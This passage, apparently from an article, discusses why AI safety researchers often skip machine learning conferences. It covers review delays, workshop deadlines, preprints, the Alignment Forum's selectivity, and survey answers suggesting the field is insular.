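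The main defence is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years elsewhere. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may not want to spend time writing papers. Gleave pointed out that researchers have usually seen a conference's important papers online before the conference begins.

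Workshops used to let authors present work soon after submitting it. Authors who met the second deadline for the 2017 safety workshop in Sydney could present less than four weeks later. For Safe ML, the wait was about nine weeks, and authors had a decision after three. The process has since become slower. For the December 2026 workshops, Zamzmi and colleagues suggested a deadline of 29 August, 15 weeks before the first workshop. One reason is that NeurIPS has required early decisions since at least 2019, to be fair to people who need visas.

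Hobbhahn's objection therefore applies to today's workshops as well as to main tracks. But authors can put a paper online the day they submit it, so the research can circulate without waiting for a slow conference. Criticism from people outside the author's circle is still delayed, and a workshop's light review may not provide much of it anyway. Comments on web forums come faster and are often detailed, but most are from people who already share the community's interests. To join the Alignment Forum, the more selective of the two main sites, authors must first earn the trust of existing members.

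Speed is also not the main reason researchers have given for not publishing at machine learning conferences. Krueger, who helped organise Aligned Artificial Intelligence, wrote in 2023 that when he asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish there, they said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to. Only the last answer concerns time, and the first is close to what the critics mean by insularity.
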